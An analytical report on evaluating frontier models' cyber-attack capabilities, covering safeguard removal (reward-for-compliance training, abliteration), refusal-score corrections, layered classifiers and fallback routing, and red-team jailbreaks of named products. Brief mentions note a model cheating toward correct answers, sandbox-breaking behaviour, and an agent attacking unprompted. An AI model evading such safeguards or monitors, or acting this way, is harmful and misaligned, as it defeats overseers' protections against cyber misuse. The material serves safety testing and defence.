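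The Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026) set more specific rules in July 2026. The instruction covers any code that uses decision logic, including AI-enabled logic, to cause an attack effect. It doesn't affect the National Security Agency's authority to test its own signals-intelligence tools. It also excludes unmodified, publicly available software, so if a unit downloads an open-weight model and runs it in a scaffold written for attacks, the model alone seems to be exempt. But the scaffold is probably covered, and the live-fire definition includes the model in the test because the model influences the result.

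The instruction lists more than twenty things for testers to consider, including some that would rarely come up for a missile. One is *co-optability*, or how easily someone could take over or reuse the tool without permission. So testing the weapon properly also means testing it as a threat, in the configuration an enemy would have after capturing it.

Each part of the department must have guidance on when changes require a retest, including when a unit uses an outside capability beyond its original scope or beyond what its testing supports. This would be hard to apply to a tool that relies on a commercial model running on the developer's servers, because the developer could tighten a classifier overnight and an agent that passed its test could stop working in the middle of an operation. A refusal that might be an intended safeguard in a product is a reliability fault in a weapon.

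In an emergency, combatant commanders can waive some of the considerations, but never all of them. They need Cyber Command's approval when they use the tool under its authorities. The department must still complete the waived tests and report what it learned.

Practice has lagged behind the rules. In January 2021, C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's weapon tester pushes for better assessments of offensive cyber tools* reported DOT&E's view that realistic testing of these tools was neither routine nor rigorous enough, and that testers needed better access to cyber experts and to intelligence on targets. The tools also expire quickly. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, said in 2019 that a guided bomb might be good for 5 to 15 years, while cyber capabilities rarely lasted six months. A test can therefore go out of date when the enemy patches a flaw, even if the weapon hasn't changed. In its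 fiscal 2025 assessment, DOT&E still had too little data for even a preliminary view of the effectiveness of Cyber Command's joint warfighting architecture, its wider set of cyber systems.

### A model used only inside its developer

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. If testers wait for a public launch, such a model could do a great deal of work without an operational test. The sensible equivalent of fielding is the day staff first give the model real work and access to real systems.

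When a company decides whether to use a model internally, its own staff are the users. The representative system is therefore the model with its internal scaffold, permissions and monitoring, however much these differ from a future public version. Testing the planned launch product would be premature, and it could be misleading if staff use the model with fewer restrictions than customers will have.

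The model could also be a threat. A dishonest employee might use it to attack the company or someone else, in which case testers should give it the access that such an employee has. Or the model might go beyond its instructions with no human attacker involved. Its tools, permissions and monitoring would then be the same ones it has at work, so testers can use the same test article for both the product and the threat. The tests would still differ. Testers tell the agent to attack when they measure its ability, but to learn whether it would attack unprompted, they have to give it ordinary work and watch what it does.

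## Testing base models and models with their safeguards removed

Testers who treat a model as a threat often remove its safeguards before measuring what it can do. The *capability-ceiling argument* for this is that safeguards can fail, so an attacker may never have to face them. Refusals can also make a skilled model look unskilled, and a developer can't tell how strong its safeguards need to be without knowing what the model can do when they are removed.

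I think the argument is mostly right, but each step has a weakness that limits how people can use the result.

### How safeguards fail

Attackers can find wording that gets past refusals and classifiers, as AISI's experts did with GPT-5.5. If they steal the weights, they can run the model without the classifiers and account rules. The developer might also loosen a safeguard by mistake or because customers complain about it.

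Attackers can also wait for an open-weight model to catch up. AISI has estimated that open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind on 3 December. If a closed model can take over a network once testers remove its safeguards, defenders may have only months before anyone can download a model with similar capabilities. The test therefore helps forecast what attackers could soon do, even if the closed model's own safeguards never fail.

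The main objection is that such a test measures a system most users never receive. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI ran Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, against the same 32-step network that Claude Mythos Preview had taken over. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. The testers had disabled the closed US models' system-level safeguards, which stay on in the public versions.

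That is a fair way to compare ability, but safeguards also matter to a criminal choosing between the public versions. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attacking, and a US model's might. K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could well be more useful to a criminal despite being less capable.

Safeguards may already be limiting attacks. By late October 2026, there was no convincing evidence of mass attacks on a serious flaw in PHP, the widely used web software. *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, by the security company Hacktron, offers two explanations: almost every recent high-profile exploit came from researchers with access to frontier models, which developers restrict and monitor, and hacking is hard to turn into money. Safeguards may therefore be only part of the reason.

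### When refusals hide ability

The clearest example comes from biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on written questions about creating biological threats. The version OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained away its refusals and improved its biology skills, it beat the expert baseline of about 20%, so the first score alone would have led evaluators to badly underestimate the model.

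Something similar may have happened in *Pentest Tests*, a hobbyist ranking by raesene that gave models six break-in scenarios. Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.5 solved none and tied for last, behind a small model running on a local machine. GPT 5.4 had solved four, so refusals or blocked requests are a likelier explanation for its successor's result than a lack of skill, but a score of zero can't confirm that.

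In cyber tests, though, some models hardly refuse at all. Gpt-oss refused none of OpenAI's cyber tasks. Its closed predecessor, o3, refused only 0.7% of the time, so Wallace and colleagues did not use a helpful-only version of it for the comparison. GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Testers can save work by counting refusals before they try to remove them. They should also check a sample of the answers for deliberately limited ones.

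### How strong the safeguards need to be

Suppose the classifiers on Heron 3, the invented model from earlier, stop 99 out of 100 attack attempts. Whether that's good enough depends on what the model can do when an attempt gets through. If it can only write clumsy phishing emails, the classifiers are probably stricter than they need to be. But if it can take over a corporate network, a 1% failure rate is alarming, because an attacker can automate the retries.

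A developer could skip the measurement, assume the worst and install the strongest safeguards it has. This is reasonable when time is short. But strong cyber safeguards also block people defending networks, and without the measurement the developer would not know whether the risk justified blocking them.

Measuring a model's ability isn't enough to judge the risk of releasing it, because attackers may already have something just as good. For gpt-oss, OpenAI gave extra weight to *marginal risk*, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models allow. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release seeming like a large increase.

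The word "ceiling" also promises too much, because a better scaffold, a bigger token budget or further training could still raise the score.

### Why a base model is usually the wrong choice

Testers might choose a base model for a test without safeguards because it has had no refusal training, but it also lacks the other training that follows pretraining. If testers ask it to break into a server, it may continue the text with a second request or an imaginary forum thread about servers. It may not write commands in a form that the scaffold can run. It also has no practice at reading error messages and trying something else over hundreds of steps.

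*Kimi K2* (2025), a paper on one of Moonshot's earlier models, describes how a developer adds these skills. After pretraining, Moonshot generated a large set of training data for agents, then trained the model by reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments.

Training after pretraining can greatly improve a model's hacking ability. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more of this training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81%. K3 had already had some of this later training. A true base model would presumably have done even worse, so testing only the pretrained weights would have missed most of the danger.

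Testers can give a base model the first half of an exploit and see whether it completes the rest, which shows what the model knows long before the finished version exists. If a developer publishes the base weights, attackers can do the later training themselves, so testers should do that training too and test the resulting model.

The term is confusing because people also use "base model" for whatever model underlies a product. In this sense, GPT-5.5 is the base model of GPT-5.5 Pro, and Wallace and colleagues write "base gpt-oss" for a model that had already learned to browse the web. In a report, "the base model" could therefore mean either a text predictor that barely follows instructions or a finished assistant without its classifiers, and readers need to know which.

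### How developers make a helpful-only model

A developer can leave the refusal examples out of the later training, which produces a separate model from the same base as the launch model. Or it can take a finished model and train the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues did the latter with gpt-oss, using a short extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell close to zero. Outsiders who have the weights can also use *abliteration*, which takes less compute. It finds the internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppresses it.

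All of these approaches could make the model worse at hacking. A sibling that branches off early may miss the final rounds of coding practice. Rewarding a model for complying doesn't teach it to answer correctly, and clumsy retraining can damage skills unrelated to refusals. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is reassuring, but answering science questions doesn't test whether a model can work through a network for 20 hours.

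The retraining could also make the model better at hacking. If the unsafe requests include hacking tasks and the reward depends on the quality of the answer, the model gets extra practice.

Little published evidence isolates the effect of removing safeguards on cyber skill. In the gpt-oss study, removing refusals brought no meaningful benefit on the cyber tests, which is unsurprising because the original model never refused them. We can infer almost nothing from this about a model that refuses often.

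Testers could learn more by running both versions on tasks that the launch version never refuses, such as fixing vulnerable code. If Heron 3's launch version solves 60 of 100 such tasks and its helpful-only version solves 52, the retraining has probably made the model somewhat less capable. The helpful-only version's attack score would then probably understate what the launch version could do after a jailbreak.

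### Correcting a score for refusals

Testers who can't get a helpful-only version sometimes correct for refusals with arithmetic. Suppose they give Heron 3's launch version 100 tasks, and it solves 35, refuses 30, and tries but fails to solve the other 35.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 35 ÷ 100 | 35% | How often does this version complete a task when someone asks once? |
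| Leave them out | 35 ÷ 70 | 50% | How often does it succeed when it tries? |
| Count them as successes | (35 + 30) ÷ 100 | 65% | What is the most it could have scored in this setup if it had never refused? |

The 35% figure suits a decision about the product, at least for users who give up after one refusal. People who want to know about the underlying skill often prefer the 50% figure, which leaves out refusals and so assumes that the model would have solved half of the refused tasks, the same share as it solved of the tasks it attempted. If it would have solved a share *q* of the refused tasks, its score without refusals would be 35 + 30*q* per cent.

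That assumption could easily be wrong, because models are more likely to refuse tasks that look like real attacks, and those may also be the hardest. If the model could have solved only a fifth of the refused tasks, the corrected score would be 41%. If the refused tasks looked like real attacks but were easy, it could be close to 65%.

The best remedy is to run the 30 refused tasks again on a version that doesn't refuse. If that version solves 12 of them, the combined score is 47%. The testers would have to state that the figure combines results from two versions, but it would be based on evidence instead of a guess about *q*.

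The effect of refusals also depends on whether retrying gets past them. If the model has an independent 30% chance of refusing each request, a user who asks five times will almost always get at least one attempt at the task. If it refuses the same 30% of tasks every time, asking again doesn't help. Testers can tell these cases apart only by repeating the tasks, and the difference matters a great deal when estimating what a patient attacker could do.

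Long attacks are especially sensitive to refusals. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of refusing at each of 32 steps, and any refusal ends the attempt. Even if it has the skill for every step, it will finish only about 52% of the time. Discarding the interrupted attempts would lose what they showed about the earlier steps, so testers should record how far each attempt got and why it stopped.

None of these corrections fixes scores that are too high. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws planted in open-source code and found that code the model remembered from training had contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined. Such a model may do worse on private code it has never seen, whether or not it refuses any requests.

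### Models that anyone can retrain

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that tests of an open-weight model should cover a reasonable range of changes a malicious user could feasibly make, including further training. Earlier open-weight releases often came with figures on how frequently the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that such figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker may not use.

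The same limit applies to Irregular's test of GLM-5.3, which used the official checkpoint. The model completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. It never refused, so refusals can't have lowered that score. But an attacker who trained the model on similar scenarios might do better, so the result is closer to a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve than to a worst-case estimate.

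### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to build the version of it that a capable attacker would build. They assumed this attacker had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't create such a model from scratch.

The researchers started from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release. They removed its refusals and used reinforcement learning to train it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, including high-school and college-level ones. The model worked in a terminal with hacking tools installed and could browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained the solutions. They held back a set of professional-level challenges and five small cyber ranges for the final test.

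After the extra training, scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. On the ranges, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

The agents mostly failed because they misjudged time limits, mishandled their tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, which had little to do with hacking knowledge. Gpt-oss had already had extensive training in general agent skills, so the researchers weren't surprised that training on a few hundred hacking challenges didn't fix these problems. They also tried training the model to imitate successful runs and having it choose the best of several possible next steps, but none of these methods added more than four percentage points.

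Repeated attempts might have worked better. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live network would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" cyber risk, the company's label for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

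This was a much better test than measuring refusals in the released version, but it wasn't quite a worst case. The scaffold was simple, and the training set contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The cyber comparison also used only o3, a closed model, so it couldn't show whether gpt-oss would improve on what attackers could already download. It probably did improve on at least one open-weight model that was already available, DeepSeek R1-0528. In later figures from CAISI, ordinary gpt-oss scored 42.2% on CVE-Bench and 49.5% on Cybench, both hacking benchmarks, while R1-0528 scored 36.0% and 35.5%.

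Retraining can add a lot of hacking skill. The jump from K3 to K3.1 Pro came from further training, although Moonshot started with a far stronger model than OpenAI's hypothetical attacker did, trained it across hundreds of subjects and may have spent much more.

### Removing the skill before release

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous by changing its training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as its later training grew. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, so it removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs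 hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

To measure the effect, Moonshot used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the target run code of the agent's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the released version.

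The cuts doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still succeeded about four times out of five. They also moved it below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model that scored 85.7% in Moonshot's test. For an attacker who cares only about this score, K3.1 Pro adds little to what was already available. This marginal-risk argument has the weakness that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

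Moonshot got these figures from its own test, and they may be weak evidence about attacks on live servers. Hacktron gave five models a working PHP exploit and asked them to adapt it to an isolated copy of a real website setup. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash never got past the first stage. This was a single task, but it suggests that the 81% score on exploits with hints overstates the success rate against real targets.

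### Whether the cut would survive retraining

Moonshot's figures compare two versions that it trained itself, so they measure how much skill the cuts removed. They don't measure how long the effect would last if an attacker tried to restore that skill in the released model.

Missing knowledge is probably harder to restore than a refusal is to remove, because an attacker who wants to undo Moonshot's cuts has to teach the model something, while training away a refusal only changes whether it uses a skill it already has. But K3.1 Pro is a strong programmer that already solves most of the tasks, so it doesn't need to learn much, and there is plenty of public writing about software flaws to train it on.

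The gpt-oss study gives some indirect evidence that a modest amount of extra training might not undo Moonshot's cuts, because training on its 264 challenges hardly improved the model. However, the filtering of gpt-oss's pretraining data seems to have removed very little biology skill, in which case an attacker would have little to restore. The data contained about half as much biology material as the data for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability, but the two models had similar biology scores once the researchers had trained the refusals out of both.

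The cost of retraining will deter many attackers. K3, on which K3.1 Pro is built, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and retraining a model that large takes far more hardware than most criminals have. But it would take only one group to retrain it and publish the weights, and Moonshot would have no way to recall them.

Testers could measure this directly by retraining the released weights on public exploit material and pausing at set levels of spending. They would test each version on flaws disclosed after the training data was collected, so that the model couldn't have memorized the answers. If $10,000 of training brought the score back to 90%, the cuts would be little better than training the model to refuse. If it took $5 million, the cuts would keep the missing skill from most criminals until someone with more money published a retrained copy.

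## Testing the deployed product with its safeguards on

An attacker who can't retrain a closed model has to get past its refusals, classifiers and account rules. Testers need to use the deployed product to learn what that attacker can do, and a developer needs the same test before deciding on a release. But the result can understate how capable the underlying model is, and it can quickly go out of date.

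### One model, two products

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same weights under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, whose members already had access to Claude Mythos Preview.

Fable's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that monitors the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model. The two results together determine whether to block the conversation. In the Claude apps, *fallback routing* then sends a blocked request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user of the switch.

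Anthropic ran its capability tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, because it wanted to measure the underlying model and because vetted defenders receive that version. It published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. The classifiers fired consistently on every cyber evaluation, so Anthropic concluded that Fable performs nearly identically to Opus 4.8 on these tasks.

| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
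|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average stages reached, out of 16, in exploiting Chrome's JavaScript engine | 10.75 | 5.56 | No separate score |
| OSS-Fuzz: open-source targets the model could crash | 80.0% | 61.5% | No separate score |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where it could also write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | No separate score |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | No separate score |
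| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | No separate score |

How much the fallback reduces an attacker's success rate depends on the task. On CyberGym, the drop is less than six percentage points. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely turned this into a full exploit, so the fallback would remove about nine in ten successes. When Fable's safeguards work, they mainly keep the public from using the model's ability to finish an exploit.

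The claim that Fable matches Opus 4.8 is an inference, though a reasonable one. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but they took an average of 27 turns. Until then the user has the stronger model, so Opus 4.8 might take over from a better starting point than it would have reached alone. The advantage is probably small. In a separate test, Anthropic set Fable to block requests without any fallback, and Fable made no progress on the cyber tasks, though nobody tried to evade the safeguards.

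The Opus 4.8 scores may also overstate the capability a Fable user gets. Anthropic obtained at least the ExploitBench results with all safeguards off, but when a public user's request goes to Opus 4.8, that model's own cyber safeguards presumably apply. Anthropic recommends that people doing dual-use work access Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program, a vetting scheme, which suggests that the ordinary version blocks some of this work.

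Test results can also depend on the interface. Anthropic (2026) explains that its programming interface has no automatic fallback by default. When it blocks a request, it returns a reason, and the customer can then choose to send the request to another model. "Fable 5" could therefore score close to zero on a hacking test through the programming interface and close to Opus 4.8 on the same test in the app. A customer who picks a different fallback model could get a third result.

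Fable is effectively Mythos 5 on most other work. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. A general coding benchmark run on the product measures the strong model, while a hacking benchmark mostly measures the weaker model Fable falls back to. So readers can't infer Fable's hacking ability from its coding scores the way they might for a product that runs on a single model.

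### What a short test of GPT-5.5 can exercise

OpenAI protected GPT-5.5 with refusal training, the two-tier monitor described earlier, account enforcement and a trusted-access programme. A test lasting a few days can examine some of these much better than others.

| Layer | What it does | What a test of a few days can show |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Makes the model decline clearly harmful requests | How often it refuses, and how easily experts can change that |
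| Topic classifier and reasoning monitor | Find cyber content, sort it by threat type and block high-risk answers | Whether they block the test requests, provided that they are switched on in the version supplied |
| Account enforcement | Reviews risky accounts, then may restrict, suspend or ban them | Very little |
| Trusted access | Gives verified users more permissive cyber capabilities | What a verified user can do, but not whether the vetting keeps attackers out |

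Refusals are the easiest layer to test because they are part of the model. OpenAI measures them on conversations kept out of training, including long agentic ones. These combine de-identified user traffic with synthetic requests for harms that rarely appear in that traffic. The examples are deliberately hard, so the scores don't estimate how often the model refuses in everyday use.

Testing the monitor requires a live system. OpenAI ran most of the evaluations in its system card offline and cautions that its estimates of disallowed content cover only the model's own behaviour. It expects lower rates in production, where the other layers of safeguards also operate. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI set the monitor to block large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the chaining of exploits unless the user has trusted access, so a tester with the wrong level of access would be testing a different policy.

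Account enforcement works too slowly for a short test to measure. OpenAI looks at an account's overall usage and apparent intent, including any escalation towards harm, and people review some cases. The thresholds for enforcement also vary between products. Testers who cooperate with the developer presumably use accounts that it has agreed not to ban, which removes this safeguard from the test. A proper test would need several weeks, ordinary accounts, and enforcement staff who don't know which accounts belong to the testers.

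Companies that build on GPT-5.5 can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole company. The identifier is optional, and an attacker who works through a company that doesn't use it may be harder to single out than one with a personal account. A test result from one type of access may therefore not hold for the other.

Testers need two exercises for trusted access, which gives verified users a more permissive version of the product. The first is an ordinary capability test, run from a verified account, to find out what the permissive version does. The second tests the vetting, and testers would have to apply under a false identity or try to take over a verified account. The second test resembles a fraud investigation more than a cyber evaluation, and a team may be good at only one of these.

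### Attempts to break the safeguards

AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it also worked in long agentic sessions. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration issue. The six-hour result therefore describes the safeguards before those updates.

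OpenAI also ran external red-teaming campaigns, in which hired experts tried to get past the safeguards. It reports that the final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from those campaigns. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses these experts found, but it doesn't show how long a new team would need to find another. OpenAI's claim also doesn't cover AISI's jailbreak.

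A brief check at the start could prevent a repeat of the configuration problem. For each safeguard layer, the developer and the testers could send a few requests that it should catch and confirm that it does. They could also record the exact settings, so that if these changed later, the testers would know which tests to repeat.

AISI also tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and its interim findings appear in Anthropic's system card. Within a few hours, the red team found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive cyber work. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete long tasks.

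AISI warned against comparing this with the six hours for GPT-5.5 and concluding that Fable is harder to break. The testing window was short, and the team spent part of it adapting its methods to a new kind of long task.

Much of the other evidence on Fable comes from tests of a different model, Opus 4.8, with similar safeguards. Anthropic's launch announcement mentions more than 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing without a universal jailbreak. A public competition accounts for roughly that much effort, with about 100,000 attempts, but its participants attacked Opus 4.8. They found two jailbreaks, each limited to a specific and fairly simple task. The classifier was the same as Fable's, but the probe was trained for Opus 4.8. A private competition on Fable itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful, but its participants couldn't use the API, which ruled out heavily automated attacks.

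Anthropic declared these differences, as a missile programme should declare a temporary part. Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards is probably a good stand-in for the classifier. It is a weaker stand-in for the whole product, because an attacker who gets past Fable's safeguards reaches a more capable model than Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker and gave it short tasks that older Claude models could usually complete. This is a sensible design because a failure is then probably due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The 5% appears to count a blocked request as a failure. In the app, a blocked request would go to Opus 4.8, so the figure understates how often an app user would complete the task. Fable 5 adds little danger in that case, because the attacker could have used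 Opus 4.8 from the start.

### A simple model of effective success

Testers can combine these measurements in one formula:

effective success = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Here *b* is the chance that an attacker evades the safeguards, *c* is the success rate without safeguards, and *f* is the success rate of the fallback model. The first term covers attackers who reach the strong model, and the second covers those whose requests go to the weaker one. If the product blocks requests instead of rerouting them, *f* is zero.

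With invented values of *c* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Chance of evading the safeguards (*b*) | With fallback | With blocking only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

With fallback, raising *b* from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the result from 0.24 to 0.56. When the safeguards are strong (low *b*), most of the remaining success comes from the fallback model, so a developer who wants to lower the result further has to reduce *f*. When the safeguards are weak (high *b*), the fallback model adds little to the result.

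The formula can also be written as *f* + *b* × (*c* − *f*), so a jailbreak can raise the score by at most the gap between the two models. That gap was about 80 percentage points on the Firefox test but less than six on CyberGym, so the same jailbreak would help someone writing browser exploits far more than it would help someone reproducing known flaws.

The model leaves out retries and bans. If each try has an independent 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, ten tries give a 65% chance of at least one success. If each failed try also carries a 20% risk of a ban that ends the campaign, that chance falls to about 34%. Real tries are not independent, because an attacker learns from each failure. A published universal jailbreak could also bring *b* close to 1 for everyone until the developer fixes it.

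It also treats evasion as all or nothing. In a long attack, the strong model may do the first 27 turns and the weak one the rest, or the attacker may get past the classifiers at some steps but not others. And *b* probably varies with the task. Both successes in Anthropic's public competition were on simpler, more dual-use tasks, so an average *b* across all tasks could overstate the danger from the most harmful ones.

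Even so, the formula helps testers plan. They can measure *c* with the safeguards off, *f* on the fallback model as users receive it, and *b* by red-teaming. After a later change, they can repeat only the measurements it affects.

### Changes after launch

By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had changed how another of Fable 5's safeguards behaved, the one that limits help with building frontier AI models, and had revised the system card to match.

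Anthropic then changed the cyber safeguards. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. The US government responded with export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

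According to Anthropic, the bypass gave an attacker almost no advantage. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model that Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. In the formula, *b* was high for this technique, but *c* and *f* were about the same. Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily someone could find the technique.

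CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI found them extremely strong. This is the best example so far of a government tester following a product through a change.

Version 5.1, released on 1 September, changed several things at once. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 98.0% of the Firefox attempts, up from 88.4%. Fable 5.1 triggered fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. It also now lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks searches of compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers.

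Anthropic again concluded that Fable's cyber performance was nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. This is plausible for requests that the classifiers catch, but someone who only asks Fable 5.1 to find flaws in source code now gets the stronger model, Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 crashed 78.7% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8 in the June tests. The practical difference may be small, because Claude Opus 5, which was already on general sale and also permitted such searches, scored 79.4%.

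Fable's cyber fallback stayed at Opus 4.8, although in June Anthropic had described the fallback as the most recent Opus model. Opus 5 produced working exploits in 52.4% of the Firefox attempts. If Anthropic had moved the cyber fallback to Opus 5, *f* on that test could have risen from 8.8% to as much as 52.4%, without any change to Fable's weights or classifiers.

Anthropic reran its automated attacker on Fable 5.1 and found the model about as robust as Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent roughly 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it did get a working exploit, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce something similar on their own. If that is wrong, testing one product in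 isolation would miss part of the risk.

Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November 2026. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's, and cyber requests that Fable blocks still go to Opus 4.8.

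The drop in blocks doesn't show whether the safeguards are still as strong. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 100 cyber requests, of which 90 were harmless. A 60% cut would leave 40 blocks whether it removed 60 harmless ones or 50 harmless ones and all ten harmful ones. To tell these cases apart, testers need to run a fixed set of harmful requests through both versions and then let experts attack the new one.

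### Wider access to the permissive version

A developer can also increase the risk without changing the model or its safeguards, by giving more people the permissive version. Access to Mythos grew in this way over the second half of 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that during the June suspension, the government first approved Mythos's return to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. By November, Anthropic had expanded the Cyber Verification Program, through which organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2.

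Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining that programme, through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks the fixes. Claude Security is a third deployed product built on the same model. Its users may not be able to give the model arbitrary instructions, so neither Mythos 5.2's scores nor Fable 5.2's would represent the product well. Testers would need to test the scanner itself to find out what a dishonest customer could get from it, for instance by pointing it at someone else's open-source code.

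OpenAI's tiers raise the same issue. The company offers trusted access to enterprise customers, verified defenders and other legitimate users, with stronger verification for more permissive capabilities. A vetting process that works for 50 well-known security firms may not work for thousands of applicants. A test of the permissive model would give the same score in both cases.

### Which changes should trigger a retest

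The formula suggests a rule for retesting: when a change affects one term, test that term again.

| Change | What it affects | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint or further training | *c*, and possibly *b* | Capability and safeguards |
| Retrained or retuned classifier | *b* | Known jailbreaks and a fixed set of harmful requests, then new attempts by experts |
| Newly permitted type of task | *b*, which becomes 1 for that task | That task, on the product as users receive it |
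| New fallback model | *f* | The fallback model, with its own safeguards on |
| Wider trusted access | The number of people who have *c* | Vetting and account monitoring |
| Credible report of a new jailbreak | *b* | The reported technique and close variations |

A new checkpoint can affect *b* because Anthropic trains each probe for a particular model. Even at launch, the evidence on capabilities and safeguards may come from different versions. AISI tested the capabilities of Mythos 5 on early checkpoints, but it tested the final launch version of Fable's safeguards.

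Small classifier changes can matter as well. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt one attack that had succeeded against an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards so that it worked against the launch configuration. That update helped the defenders, but an update meant to reduce false alarms could make attacks easier.

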